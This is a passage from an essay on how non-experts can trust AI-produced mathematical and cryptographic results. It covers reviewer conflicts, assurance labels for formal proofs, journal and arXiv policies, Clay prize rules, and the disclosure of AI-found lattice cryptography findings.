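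Reviewers paid by the company have a reason to be lenient, especially if they hope for more work. Financial auditing has the same problem, because firms pay their own auditors. A journal or society could reduce the problem by choosing the reviewer itself and charging the company the same fee whatever the verdict. Formal statements are also short and public, so other specialists can expose a careless certificate. But if a field has only twenty suitable reviewers and a company hires ten of them as consultants, independent reviewers become hard to find.

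### Levels of assurance

People who can't follow a review could still use a label that tells them how far the checking has gone. Kallel and El Louadi suggest four levels:

| Label | What has happened | What users still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel checked | Software has accepted the proof | That the formal statement means what people think |
| Statement separated | The statement is also in a short file of its own, ready for outsiders to audit | The same, but an expert can check it more easily |
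| Statement audited | A named expert has compared the statement with the original question | The expert's judgement |
| Audited and explained | Someone has also argued in print that the two match | That other experts have found no fault with the argument |

They put OpenAI's August results at "statement separated". Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalised, already carries a similar notice. It says that Lean's kernel has accepted the formalisations, but that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

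A single scale can't capture everything, though. Kallel and El Louadi write that the unit distance result in effect reached the top level in May, but people trusted it because mathematicians had read and rewritten the argument, not because of a kernel or an audited formal statement. Jiang and colleagues separate six kinds of evidence, including whether the statement is faithful, how far the proof has been verified, what people contributed, and whether outsiders have reviewed it. This approach is more accurate than a single label but harder for non-experts to use.

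Somebody also has to award the labels. If companies label their own results, "statement audited" may come to mean only that an employee looked at the statement. Printing the expert's name next to the label would help readers notice this.

### Human explanations, peer review and public laboratories

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks mathematical organisations to set extra standards for results that come from automated techniques. It suggests requiring human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. It also says that results should keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications, and that press releases and blog posts can support peer review or community scrutiny but can't replace them.

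The declaration is not binding, however. The Riemann proof came without a usable description of the argument, yet the community established that it was correct faster than any journal could have. A rule requiring a human description first might have delayed the announcement for years.

It therefore makes more sense to require a human description for journal publication than for announcing a result. The description adds little certainty to a theorem that several proof-checking kernels have accepted, but it gives specialists something they can question, adapt and explain to others. It matters more when there is no formal proof, because referees may then have no other practical way to check the argument.

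The declaration also calls for public laboratories that study automated mathematics and are administratively and financially independent of industry. Their staff could test AI systems and review statements without company funding. The US institute that Avigad directs, funded by the National Science Foundation, is a step in this direction. The declaration includes no budget, and a public laboratory would struggle to match the computing power of a leading AI company. But checking often needs far less computing power, as with the short version of the Riemann proof.

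### Journal rules and the arXiv cap

Journals' rules on AI mostly concern disclosure and responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* agrees, and asks mathematicians to add a section to each paper listing the tools they used. The London Mathematical Society has its own policy on AI and publications.

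These rules take authors little effort to follow, but they depend on honesty. Readers who know that an author used AI also still don't know whether anyone checked the output. Hexagon requires contributors to state how much of their submission they understand, which is more informative if they answer truthfully.

arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers before review, has gone further. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month, in every field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every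 five papers.

The cap affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers in a month. It applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the monthly submission cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time instead of how much science people are doing. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, so a newcomer who works alone and has two papers rejected must wait until the next month, while a member of a large team can ask a colleague to submit. The cap is therefore hardest on people with the fewest connections, though a delay of a few weeks is fairly mild gatekeeping.

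The submission cap does little directly for readers who can't judge a paper. It may give moderators more time for each submission, but moderators don't referee the proofs.

### Waiting for the Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers million-dollar prizes for solving problems such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Under its 2018 rules, a solution can win a prize only after it has appeared in a recognised publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute.

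The Riemann proof may already meet the last condition, but a note and an archive of code are unlikely to count as the required kind of publication. If a suitable publication appeared in mid-2027, the institute could consider an award from mid-2029.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is subject to the same wait. The proof includes an outside force, which two of the four statements in the official problem description allow, and a proof of any one of the four would qualify. The rules predate AI proofs of this kind, so the institute may also have to decide who should get the money.

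Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a precedent for a solution that its author never sent to a journal. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years working out and publishing the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its Millennium Prize in 2010, but he turned it down. The award was strong evidence that the proof was right, but it came seven years after he finished posting it. A delay that long hardly matters for the Poincaré conjecture, but it would matter a great deal for a result about encryption, where people would need to know sooner.

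### How a result about lattices became advice

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to read the protected data. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacements. Two of them are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures.

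On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal version of Claude had found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of problem behind both standards, while the other three support the security of lattice systems.

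Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier, on 16 November. CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts that advises on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system and what to tell the people affected. It published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

The verdict depends on how the cost of the attack grows. The standards build their lattices from blocks of size n, and k is the number of blocks. For a fixed k, the new attack takes roughly 2^(c(log₂ n)²) steps, where c is some constant, whereas the cost of older attacks grows exponentially with n. Suppose that c is 16 and that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps. Both figures are invented, but they show the pattern:

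| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

The new attack takes less computation than earlier attacks only for very large blocks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. With help from AI models, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Cryptographers call such an attack "galactic" and care about it because someone may improve it.

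CIRG then told users what to do:

- Keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.
- Choose the highest security level that each application can support.
- Consider combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one break doesn't expose everything.
- Design systems so that individual schemes are quick to replace.

Someone who had heard only that AI had found an attack on the new standards might well have put off the switch, which is the opposite of what CIRG advised.

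The next day the security company Trail of Bits published simpler advice. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells researchers that they have a new line of attack to explore. Ryan advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is riskier than leaving them alone, and tells everyone else that they can stop worrying. Ryan expected NIST to need weeks or months to work out the consequences. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but it gave no technical details.

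Users therefore had expert advice on the day of publication and an official position three days later. But rumours had been spreading for two weeks by then, including false claims that RSA, a widely used older method, had been broken. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence confirmed a practical break when CIRG launched, just before the papers came out. Earlier publication would have ended the rumours sooner, but it would have left users with an alarming paper and no expert advice on how to respond.

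### How much the advice depends on the proofs

When Martin reported on the papers, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. Lean had accepted formal versions, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. On Kallel and El Louadi's scale, the results had not reached "statement audited".

Most of the advice would still hold if the attack contained a mistake. The attack is impractical even if it works, and if it fails, the standards are at least as safe as people thought before, so it makes sense to continue the switch either way. A mistake in the three supportive papers would matter more, because CIRG counts some of their results as evidence that systems based on less structured lattices are secure.

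CIRG's confidence also depends partly on Anthropic's statement to the panel that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack the main lattice systems. This is reassuring only if Claude tried hard, so CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Kallel and El Louadi ask for a list of failures, which would serve the same purpose.

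In July, Anthropic published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic itself assured readers, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that no system in use was affected. Independent review improved on this in November, when people could hear it from a panel whose listed members have no affiliation with Anthropic.

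However, panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky has a competing interest, because he helped design the schemes behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Such conflicts are hard to avoid, since the people who know a system best are often the ones who built it. CIRG doesn't look protective in its statement, where it warns that the attack will probably improve and urges NIST to standardise alternatives.

### Findings that the public cannot see

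Two days after the lattice papers came out, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use. They described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). They did not say which methods were affected. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to the new standards.

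Outsiders tried to work out the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the agency's new advice with its usual recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other guesses. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

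Secrecy can be justified here, since publishing a practical attack before people have replaced the affected systems would help criminals. But users who can't check the mathematics also can't tell which expert to believe. Soghoian worries that they will rush to replace their systems and cause outages, and notes that NIST's statement doesn't seem to address the secret findings.

As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have agreed to keep them secret, and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke out. A reviewer who takes no money from a company or government can therefore still depend on it for information. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography, and that it wants to require security clearances for any future work and to see the findings first. Under such rules, few of the people able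 to check a result would be free to tell the public what they had found.
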